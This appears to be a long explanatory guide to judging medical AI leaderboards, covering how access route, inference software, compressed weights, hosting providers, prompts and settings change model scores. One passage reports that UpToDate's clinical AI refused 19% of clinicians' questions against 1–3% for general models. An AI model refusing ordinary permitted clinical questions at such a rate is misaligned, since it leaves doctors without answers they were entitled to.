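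Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, asked five chat products with internet access to find the errors in 100 prescriptions. ChatGPT came last, finding 45% of the errors, while the Chinese product Kimi found 70%. The paper lists ChatGPT's "web version" as gpt-4o-mini, the API name of a small model from 2024. But the test ran from 8 to 10 April 2026, when the Stanford team was finding GPT 5.3 and 5.4 in the same product. Either the test compared an old, small model with much newer ones, or the label is wrong and the model that came last is unknown. In both cases, the result is a poor reason for a hospital to rule out ChatGPT.

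Even so, testing the product makes sense when staff will use it. An API test of ChatGPT-4o would have missed nearly all of its referrals to outside help. The product's search, filters and refusals also affect the answers that the patient's doctor sees. However, product tests are harder to reproduce, because a later team can retype the prompts but can't request the same version. Typing prompts by hand is also slow and introduces small differences in text and formatting.

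Testing the right product isn't enough if the test uses it in a way people never would. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team objected that the researchers had demanded a multiple-choice answer after a single message. OpenAI repeated the test and allowed follow-up questions, which the model produced in over 80% of the worrying cases. Asking for more information is better than false reassurance, but it isn't yet a correct judgement of urgency.

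### General models against clinical tools

On 12 June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues. Oermann's laboratory is at NYU Langone Health. The team used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 conversations from HealthBench and 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU's secure copy of GPT. Three AI models graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote. For the clinicians' questions, three of twelve physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written it.

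The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' reports and the authors' answers, describes how the team accessed each system. The team queried the general models through APIs, with temperature set to 0 and search on. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI had no public API, so someone entered each question in a browser. The file also includes the physicians' ratings. The other scores come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* and, for GPT-5.2 on MedQA, The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*.

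| System | Route | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | API | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | API | 94.2% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | API | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Google Search | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Browser, by hand | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Browser, by hand | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

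One reviewer objected that the two routes differ in hidden prompts, search, answer length and safety rules, so the gap can't be attributed to the difference between general and clinical models. The authors agreed that this limits the comparison, but said they could test the clinical tools only in a browser. They thought testing the general models in a browser too would have added more uncontrolled differences.

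Taking the Stanford audit's 3.4 points off GPT-5.2's scores would cut its lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA from 4.6 points to about 1, but leave most of its 25-point lead on HealthBench. This gives only a rough idea of how much the access route could matter, because the audit used other tests and had search turned off.

Timing may also have favoured the general models. The first version of the paper compared the clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the team later replaced these with newer models. They list two access dates for each clinical tool, in autumn 2025 and February 2026. They added the clinicians' questions after the first reviews, so the February date may apply only to those questions. If so, the MedQA and HealthBench columns compare general models from February with clinical tools from the previous autumn.

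UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions, while the three general models refused between 1% and 3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers would average about 3.7, roughly level with the general models. That is the most favourable assumption for UpToDate, since refusals may well have earned good marks for safety. But doctors have reason to mark down a product that refuses nearly one question in five, and an API test of the underlying model might not show those refusals.

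The comparison is more useful to a hospital choosing between building its own assistant on an API and buying OpenEvidence than to a doctor choosing between the ChatGPT website and OpenEvidence, because only the hospital's choice is close to what the team tested.

The vendors objected, and OpenEvidence wrote to the journal asking for a retraction and an apology, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. It said that the general models had seen the public questions and answers in training. It also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence had refused the team's request for API access for an in-house medical AI. The team had submitted the paper on 1 December 2025. Oermann said that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

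Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, told Palmer that AI graders tend to reward answers that resemble their own (*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, 2026). He also thought the paper overstated what such a limited study could establish.

Contamination is a fair objection to the first two tests, but it doesn't apply to the clinicians' questions, which had never been public. OpenEvidence's dismissal of exam questions is also awkward because, as Kucharski points out, the company advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025.

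Two other studies favoured the clinical tools. In one, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general models, but OpenEvidence supplied the questions from its own users, helped run the data collection and paid the physicians. In the other, NOHARM, the team reached four clinical tools through APIs. By Palmer's account, the clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, against 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. NOHARM also used different questions and grading from the NYU study, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to the API. The API may explain part of it, because NOHARM's results were lower when cases were entered by hand.

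### Who is able to run a test

Anyone with an API account can run thousands of questions through a general model. With most clinical tools, testers need the company's permission or must enter the questions by hand. The NYU team manually entered 1,100 questions into each of two tools, for a total of 2,200 entries.

The NOHARM team asked clinical AI companies for API access, but several did not grant it until the researchers published sample cases, their grading rubric and code. Results for OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health followed, but the paper does not include UpToDate's tool. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, told Palmer that it weighs each research request carefully. Daniel Nadler, who runs OpenEvidence, said the company would decide case by case, would want a say in how researchers run the tests and would not want multiple-choice benchmarks used.

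Access on such terms can skew a leaderboard because a company that expects a bad result can stay out. Companies could also have tuned their tools to the sample cases before granting access. Wu and colleagues checked for this in the NOHARM data by comparing scores on the published cases with scores on cases they had kept private. The two sets of scores were closely correlated (0.95), and no system showed the pattern expected from memorised answers. The endpoint that a vendor opens to researchers may also behave differently from the product that doctors use.

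Software can enter the queries, but a chat product's terms of use may forbid automated browsing, even for research. Wang and colleagues warn that other teams could face legal or practical barriers if they repeat the audit. Wang's team sent at most 150 queries every three hours, partly to respect the companies' limits. At that rate, running one system through the nine benchmarks five times, a total of 7,290 queries, takes about six days without a break. The team also needed eleven paid accounts.

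Using real patient records further limits which systems a hospital can test. In the United States, a hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before an outside company can handle identifiable records on its behalf. A hospital may have one for its own secure copy of GPT but none for a consumer chat product or a new clinical tool. It can then test only the GPT copy on its records, and a leaderboard built on those records will leave out the other two.

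Researchers get around this by changing the data. The NYU team removed identifying details from its clinicians' questions. For NOHARM, physicians rewrote each case, altering ages, test results and other details that didn't affect the advice. The team also asked the clinical AI companies for endpoints that would not store the prompts, mainly to keep the test cases from leaking. Researchers can send rewritten cases to more systems, but these cases may lack some of the clutter of a real record.

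### Matching the route tested to the route in use

1. Write down exactly what staff will open: the product, the account tier, the mode, and whether search and memory are on. If a vendor's software calls a model in the background, ask the vendor for the model name, the system prompt and the host, since copies on different hosts can also differ.
2. Find the route behind the leaderboard row, for instance in MedHELM's run entry. If a board doesn't state the route, don't assume that it tested the chat product.
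3. Go through the layers in the first table and note each one that differs or is unknown. A difference in search or the system prompt is enough to treat the ranking as a shortlist only.
4. Run a local test through the intended route, with questions like those staff will ask and no patient data that the contract doesn't cover. If the API is available too, send each question to both on the same day and repeat it several times.
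5. Don't expect a small test to settle a small difference. If the two routes disagree on a tenth of the questions, 100 questions will reliably reveal only a gap of about nine points, and a gap of three points takes nearly 900.
6. Keep every answer with its date, the label on the screen and the settings. Repeat part of the test when the label changes, and occasionally when it doesn't.

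## How hosting, compression and inference software change the score of one model

A tester can request a dated snapshot through an API, set the temperature to 0, send the same question twice and still get two different answers. The difference comes from the hardware and software that run the model. The provider of a closed model controls both. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has to choose the hardware, the software and often a compressed copy of the weights, and each choice can change the score.

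Most of the studies below tested models on maths, science, coding or general questions. Only two used medical questions: a test of small models in paediatric endocrinology and Medmarks' test of compressed models.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and at temperature 0 the software picks the token with the highest score. Computing each score takes many multiplications and additions, and the computer rounds the intermediate results.

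Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The 16-bit numbers that models commonly use are about this precise.

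GPUs, the chips that run most models, finish their parallel work in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that this is not the main reason answers vary, though it had been a common explanation. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

The number of other requests a server is handling can change a model's answer, although no text leaks from one user's request into another's. To save time, the server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which *Defeating nondeterminism in LLM inference* describes as effectively random from the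 user's point of view. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarised the analysis, quotes its warning that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

Rounding usually makes no difference, because one token is much more probable than the others. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. If the near-tie is between "stable" and "unstable" before "angina", the two answers may recommend different care. This can happen at many more points in a long answer than in a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines sent the same request to Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers.

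Engineers can fix this by writing software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines released code that does so, but it slows the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original. With a fixed random seed, the LMSYS version also gives repeatable answers at temperatures above 0. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues instead stored the weights in 16 bits but calculated in 32, which makes the rounding errors much smaller.

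Both remedies are for whoever runs the model, so a customer of a closed API usually can't apply them. They also make an answer repeatable only on one particular setup, and another program can be just as repeatable but give a different answer.

### Different inference engines

An inference engine is the software that runs a trained model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 of them and tested five popular ones against a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, none of them medical. They kept the weights, 16-bit precision, prompts, GPU and temperature (0) the same, and sent one prompt at a time so that batching couldn't affect the results.

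The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models on two of the benchmarks. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions.

| Software | GSM8K: DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K: Qwen3 4B | GPQA: DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GPQA: Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 90.83 | 33.33 | 35.86 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 90.45 | 31.82 | 38.89 |
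| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 90.45 | 35.86 | 35.35 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 90.75 | 27.27 | 37.88 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 90.45 | 31.31 | 34.85 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 90.47 | 33.84 | 34.81 |

The largest gap in the study is in the first column, where the DeepSeek model scored 16.6 points lower with Ollama than with the reference. Across all 20 pairs of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst engine was about 3.3 points. Pape and colleagues ran each test twelve times, and most engines got exactly the same maths and science scores every time. Averaging more runs on one engine would therefore not remove the gaps.

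Rounding explains little of the 16.6-point gap. Ollama adds an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt, even when the tester has set it to leave the prompt unchanged. By default, it also applies a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words and hurts its step-by-step reasoning. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. These gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap. LMDeploy also added a marker, and removing it recovered 4.70 points. Qwen3 4B doesn't use such a marker, which helps explain why its maths scores barely differ.

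Smaller differences remained after the team corrected these defaults. Turning individual speed optimizations on or off changed GPQA scores by up to about 3.5 points, or seven questions, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them.

The choice of inference engine rarely changed the order of the models. Pape and colleagues ranked five models for each engine and benchmark, and 19 of the 20 rankings matched the reference ranking. This is not very surprising, because most of the models' scores were far apart. The exception was on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B narrowly beat the DeepSeek model with the reference software, by 71 correct answers to 66, but lost by 70 to 71 with LMDeploy.

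A hospital could run models of this size itself. Medmarks ran its open-weight models on vLLM, so a hospital that picks one from that leaderboard and installs it in Ollama has changed the inference engine, and perhaps the prompt too. Readers often can't check which engine a paper used. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 machine-learning papers that ran models locally but shared no code, and found that only 36% named the engine.

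*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check, in which small medical models answered 91 questions from a self-assessment programme for specialists in children's hormone disorders. The best four models then repeated the test on a second computer with a newer version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. Random sampling was off both times.

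Depending on the model, between 45% and 75% of the answers stayed the same. The number of correct answers differed by four for one model, two for another and one for each of the other two, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A leaderboard would have shown almost the same scores, even though Meditron3-8B had changed more than half of its answers.

The paper attributes the changes to CUDA, but the second computer also had a different GPU, so the test can't separate their effects. The models got only about a third of the five-option questions right. They were probably close to guessing on many of them, which makes their answers easy to change. A stronger model might well change fewer answers.

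### Compressed copies

Quantization rounds a model's parameters to a lower numerical precision. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 30 GB at 8 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits, so quantization can make it fit on a single graphics card. The rounding happens once, when somebody makes the compressed copy, and at 4 bits it is far coarser than the rounding during calculation.

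Warner and colleagues measured how compression changes scores on Medmarks' medical tasks. They ran two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. For each version, they compared the 16-bit original with the official 8-bit copy and with 8-bit and 4-bit copies from the user community. The 8-bit copies scored only very slightly lower than the originals, while the 4-bit copies showed a small but consistent drop on most of the datasets.

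This is the most relevant evidence for a medical leaderboard, though it covers only one model family at one size. Warner and colleagues cite earlier work that also found losses beginning at 4 bits and growing at 3 or 2 bits and in smaller models. A 4-bit copy of a small model on a hospital laptop could therefore do noticeably worse than the model's leaderboard score. Medmarks includes the precision in some model names, such as "GLM 4.7 FP8", where FP8 is an 8-bit format.

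### One model from many providers

A hospital without suitable hardware can rent an open-weight model from a provider, which chooses the engine, the precision and the default settings. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints, or provider-hosted copies, of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Prices varied by a factor of about three and speeds by a factor of twelve.

The paper gives two figures for the accuracy gap on AIME 2025, a maths competition. The gap is 12.5 points in the introduction and a table caption, but 9.5 points in the results section. The smaller figure is better supported because it matches the table itself, where accuracy ranges from 41.5% to 51.0%.

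Even that figure needs caution. Six endpoints with labels such as "FP8" or "Turbo" scored 9.0 points lower on average than the other 13. The gap between the best and worst endpoints is only half a point larger than that, so the best can be barely above its group's average and the worst barely below its own. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so scores this steady would require averaging very many runs.

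Gao and colleagues blame compression and compare the 8-bit endpoints with a 16-bit "reference". But as Warner and colleagues point out, OpenAI released gpt-oss with part of its weights already in a 4-bit format, so it is unclear why 8-bit hosting would lower the score by nine points. The providers may also have differed in other ways. Medmarks' test is a better guide to compression in medicine because it compared copies of the same model on medical tasks. The two results may not conflict, since Gao and colleagues report that 8-bit copies lose points on maths and code but show no difference on quick tests of general knowledge.

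Endpoints also differ in how much text they can handle. Those in Token Arena remained accurate up to somewhere between 90,000 and 130,000 tokens. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also found that hosts of the same model differ in length limits and error handling, though it didn't test answer quality. On a benchmark with long patient records, an endpoint that rejects the longest ones would lose points for reasons unrelated to medical ability.

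A single row on a leaderboard can combine results from several endpoints. Warner and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview through both the makers' own APIs and one from the company Prime Intellect. Services such as OpenRouter, which forward each request to one of several providers, can also mix endpoints without the tester noticing.

In October 2026 Parikh audited 104 OpenRouter endpoints for 14 open models, using 96 questions, such as "Name a smell", that have one-word answers. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so Parikh recorded these frequencies for 94 models, then worked out which model was most likely to have produced an endpoint's answers. In a test, the method picked the right model 92.5% of the time from 40 answers.

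Parikh could score 96 of the endpoints, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. The other four had different explanations:

- An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. It gave its name as Gemma 4, and its bills matched the way Gemma 4 divides text into tokens. The provider said that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts.
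- One for Kimi K2.5 was probably serving the right model with reasoning switched off.
- One for Mistral Small 3.2 and one for DeepSeek V4 Flash remain unresolved. The first is the developer's own API.

On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a provider, and four went to the endpoint that was serving Gemma 4. A leaderboard that tested Maverick this way could have published a score that mixed two companies' models under one name.

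Two endpoints can match and still behave differently. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did and one did so 38% of the time. Parikh also found 19 endpoints that billed for more input than other hosts of the same model. A surplus usually means the provider has added text to the prompt or formatted it differently.

### Checking whether an endpoint serves the claimed model

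Providers are harder to catch when they use the claimed model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this case in *API-TAIL*. The tester needs the claimed model's weights and a GPU to run them on.

1. Send the endpoint a varied set of prompts, 200 in the main tests, and keep the answers.
2. Run the claimed model locally and look up the probability it gives to each token in those answers. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high values.
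3. Give each answer a score, z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal to expect at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. If the claimed model wrote the answer, z should usually be near 0.
4. Find the one temperature at which the 200 scores add up to as close to 0 as possible. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift all the answers together, and this step removes most of that shift.
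5. Count the answers that still have a z above 3, and flag the endpoint if there are too many. To set the limit, the team generated answers from the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, penalties and precisions. They chose a limit that none of these would exceed in more than about 5% of audits. It came to between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

The team tried the test on 26 endpoints that they believed served the advertised model, based on the providers' documentation and a short check. The false-alarm rate was below 1% at 23 of them and no higher than 6.9% at the other three. To measure detection, they mixed in real answers from other models. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and the median was 99%.

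The three weak results all involved the previous release of the same model. The test detected that release 33% or 42% of the time with short answers, depending on the host. It almost never detected it with long answers from the developer's own platform, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. The test is therefore good at detecting a different kind of model but can miss a swap between neighbouring versions.

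An endpoint can be flagged without cheating. One that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. The flag is still useful to a leaderboard, because the endpoint isn't giving the answers that the plain model would.

The effect of a partial model swap depends on the substitute. If 10% of the answers come from a model that scores 20 points lower, the total score falls by two points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores but not to make a good model look bad.

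The method doesn't work for closed models because outsiders don't have the weights. Parikh's questions work without them, as long as the tester has a trustworthy set of earlier answers to compare with. But the questions are easy to recognise, so a dishonest provider could send them to the real model.

### When the provider's servers go wrong

A model can also get worse by accident while its name and version stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to several Claude models in August and September 2025.

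The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally gave unsuitable tokens a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third was a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token. It came to light after Anthropic tried to fix a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

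In the worst hour, a 1,000-question test of Sonnet 4 would have sent about 160 questions to the wrong servers on average. The share could have been much higher or lower for an individual tester, because follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server. It also depended on the host. The first fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud, and it affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's.

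Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company gives no benchmark scores for the affected weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much a leaderboard score would have changed. The drop may have been small on a multiple-choice exam and larger on long clinical notes, where one wrong token can affect everything after it.

### What to pin, log and repeat

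What a tester can control depends on who runs the model. The table draws partly on the advice of Pape and colleagues.

| Where the model runs | Pin before the test | Log with the answers | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | Commit hash, precision, engine and version, GPU, CUDA version, batch size, prompt template and repetition penalty | The exact tokens that reach the model, and any answers that stop at the length limit | Part of the test on a second engine |
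| One provider's API | Provider, snapshot and every setting the API offers | Date and time, input tokens billed, errors, retries and any system fingerprint (a code that some providers change when they alter their servers) | A small fixed set of questions on several days |
| A router such as OpenRouter | One named provider, with fallbacks to others switched off | The provider and model behind each answer, as well as the items in the row above | The same fixed set, plus an identity check before and after the test |

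Testers who run a model on their own hardware should set every option explicitly, even when the default looks right, because the biggest gap that Pape and colleagues found came largely from defaults. A deterministic mode is worth the extra time for a published score, but testers still need the run on a second engine to see how much of the score depends on the software.

When the models run on someone else's servers, it helps to spread the test over several days and mix the order of the models, so that a fault on one day doesn't lower only one model's score. The fixed set should include some long answers, and the tester should compare individual answers as well as the total score, since D'Amario and colleagues saw many answers change while accuracy stayed level. More repeats are needed when the scores are close.

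If the fixed set suddenly gives worse results or the billed token counts change, the tester should stop and ask the provider what has changed. The tester should not average answers from before the change with answers from after it. If the provider can't explain the change, the board can publish the two results separately with their dates.

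## Checking that every model had the same prompts, settings and grader

In a September 2025 copy of the *Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard*, Google's Med-PaLM 2 ranks one place above OpenAI's GPT-4, with an average score of 84.09% against 82.97%, but the two models were not tested in the same way. The board's own software runs models "zero-shot", meaning the prompt contains no worked examples. Google had published no zero-shot scores for Med-PaLM 2, so the board's makers copied its five-shot scores, which came from prompts with five example questions and answers. They copied GPT-4's scores from another paper and Gemini 1.0's from a third.

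The makers explain this above the table, but in the table only Med-PaLM 2's row has a label. The technical details beside the scores don't help either. Google never offered Med-PaLM 2 for download, yet its row has the same commit hash as an unrelated open model at the top of the table. Gemini 1.0's hash differs by one character from that of Flan-PaLM, an older Google model. Two real hashes would not be so alike, so somebody probably typed these in as placeholders.

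The differences in method could easily be worth more than Med-PaLM 2's lead of 1.12 points. Eight choices matter most:

| Choice | Signs of unequal treatment |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt files differ between models, or some scores come from papers |
| Worked examples | Only some rows have a label such as "5-shot" |
| Answer order | Each model got its own random order |
| Reasoning effort | Some names have "high" or "thinking" beside them and others have nothing |
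| Tools | Only some models could search, calculate or run code, or one model's tool calls often failed |
| Output limit | Many of one model's answers stop in mid-sentence |
| Answer extraction | The software could not read many of one model's answers |
| Grader | The grader changed between rows, or is itself on the board |

### Instructions

MedHELM's makers write one prompt for each benchmark and send it to every model, but that prompt may suit some models better than others. Several members of the team measured this effect in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025). They ran six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, and compared the usual prompt with four alternatives, including one that asked the model to reason step by step.

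The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MedCalc-Bench, the clinical arithmetic set with the question about bleeding risk.

| Model | Usual prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34.0 | 34.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.7 | 20.8 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gained almost nothing from the new prompt. It is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem before answering whether or not the prompt asks it to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the team ran without its reasoning mode, gained 14.3 points, which eliminated o3-mini's lead. The margins of error are about 3 points, so the scores in the last column show no clear difference between the two models.

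With the usual prompt, the scores for the five models that were also in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* match that paper's. In that paper, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, beat all the others on this benchmark by about 12 points or more. A hospital would not see that gap between Claude and the reasoning models if it asked Claude to show its working.

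The prompt had less effect on the overall result. When each model used its best prompt, the order changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but o3-mini still had the best average rank. The count of five is a little too high, because each model's best score from several attempts at the same questions reflects luck as well as ability.

The layout of a prompt can change how models rank. In one alternative prompt, Aali and colleagues kept the usual instruction and changed only the format around it. On HeadQA, a set of 1,000 questions in the style of medical exams, GPT-4o fell from 90.6% to 86.4% and from second place to fourth, while o3-mini rose from 89.3% to 90.9% and from third place to first. Most of these scores are within a few points of each other, so a small change can reorder the models.

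Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) ranks eleven models on a non-medical task, following instructions to avoid something. Rewording changed the order of between 7.4% and 24.1% of model pairs, depending on the new wording. With one wording, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that models that interpret medical images gave substantially different predictions for four prompts with the same meaning, especially the weaker open models.

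One remedy is to use several prompts and publish the results for all of them. The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard*, a board for emergency medicine in six languages, does most of this. For each task it gives the average over the prompts, the standard deviation and the best prompt's score. On its Italian diagnosis task, with worked examples, the results for two models were:

| Model | Average over prompts | Standard deviation | Best prompt |
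|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 56.92 | 1.36 | 58.35 |
| MedGemma 27B | 40.74 | 30.72 | 58.98 |

MedGemma, Google's medical model, narrowly beats phi-4 with its best prompt but scores 16 points lower on average. The board seems to use three prompts, which would imply that MedGemma scored about 59, 58 and 5. A score of 5 on a multiple-choice task looks more like a formatting failure than a lack of medical knowledge. A hospital with staff to test prompts could get good results from either model, but one that plans to write one prompt and not revise it would be safer with phi-4.

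### Worked examples and answer order

Worked examples in a prompt can raise or lower a score. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma 4B, a small model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model got 47.6% right with no examples and 35.7% with three. The examples also made it favour some answer letters much more strongly, whatever the question.

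Including examples in the prompt improved scores on eCREAM's Greek tasks, in which a model extracts terms and relationships from clinical text. MedGemma 27B scored 62.99 with examples and 50.34 without. These tasks require output in an exact format, which examples can show, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only a letter. Examples also reversed the order of two other models, with Google's gemma-2-9b scoring 0.6 points higher than the much larger Qwen2.5-32B without examples and 3.8 points lower with them.

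In these two results, the effect of examples on models from the same family differs by about 25 points. Subtracting a standard amount therefore cannot correct Med-PaLM 2's five-shot score.

The order of the answer options matters too. Warner and colleagues ran most of Medmarks' multiple-choice sets three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled, and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores. The effect was clearest on M-ARC, a set of 100 questions designed to catch inflexible reasoning. To see how much scores vary without shuffling, they also ran three leading models repeatedly with the order fixed.

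| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A spread of 0.11 is 11 questions. Grok 4's score evidently depends on the order, but GPT-5.1's two figures are too close to conclude much from, because a spread calculated from a few runs is unreliable. Across the benchmarks, smaller models tended to be affected more.

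Sadanandan and Behzadan report a far larger effect. MedGemma 4B changed its answer 59.1% of the time when they reordered the options, and its accuracy fell by up to 27.4 percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 47.6%, that would leave about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have memorised the original letters, or the software may not have updated the answer key to match the new order. In another of their tests, accuracy averaged 45.1% over four different orders, a much smaller loss that is probably a better guide to how the model handles new questions.

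Keeping the answer options in their original order for every model favours any model that has memorised the answer letters or tends to choose the letters that are often right. It is better to shuffle the options several times, give every model the same set of orders and average the results.

### Reasoning effort and tools

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have three levels, and Warner and colleagues ran all of them on Medmarks' 19 automatically gradable benchmarks. The larger model, gpt-oss 120b, came 11th of 71 entries at high effort, 12th at medium and 19th at low. The smaller one, gpt-oss 20b, came 27th, 32nd and 44th. If a leaderboard lists "gpt-oss 20b" without the level, its rank could therefore be up to 17 places too high or too low for a hospital that uses a different level.

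Medmarks labels these rows clearly, but the leading closed models in its table ran at different reasoning settings. Each used its default, which was high effort for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, medium for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and no reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini came first with a win rate of 0.663, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.640. Moving from medium to high effort added 0.009 to the win rate of gpt-oss 120b and 0.016 to that of gpt-oss 20b. If GPT-5.1 gained about as much, it would still be second, though this is a guess from different models. Claude's place is harder to interpret because it came fourth, just ahead of GPT-5.2, without using its reasoning mode.

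Tools raise a similar problem. Warner and colleagues repeated MedCalc-Bench with a calculator and a tool for running code, which should help with arithmetic. Some models improved greatly, some hardly changed and some got worse. GLM 4.7, a large open-weight model, missed 219 questions with tools that it had answered correctly without them. In nearly half of those cases, the software could not read the format of the final answer. In 13 cases, Gemini 3 Pro Preview received the right result from a tool and then submitted something else.

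The testing software may be part of the problem. Warner and colleagues suspect that the older type of API connection they used made GPT-5.1 and the gpt-oss models lose their reasoning between tool calls. Giving every model the same tools treats them equally only if the software correctly passes on each model's requests and results. Reading a few complete transcripts from each model is usually enough to find such a problem.

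### Output limits and answer extraction

The same output limit affects some models much more than others. Medmarks allowed 32,000 tokens per answer, roughly the length of a short book. Most models almost never reached the limit, but Mirothinker 1.5 30B, a reasoning model, reached it in 13% of runs and DASD 30B-A3B in 8%. Raising the limit could add at most 13 points to Mirothinker's accuracy, and probably far fewer, because models tend to write more on questions they get wrong. Few doctors would wait for such a long answer, so counting these runs as failures is reasonable as long as the leaderboard publishes how many there were.

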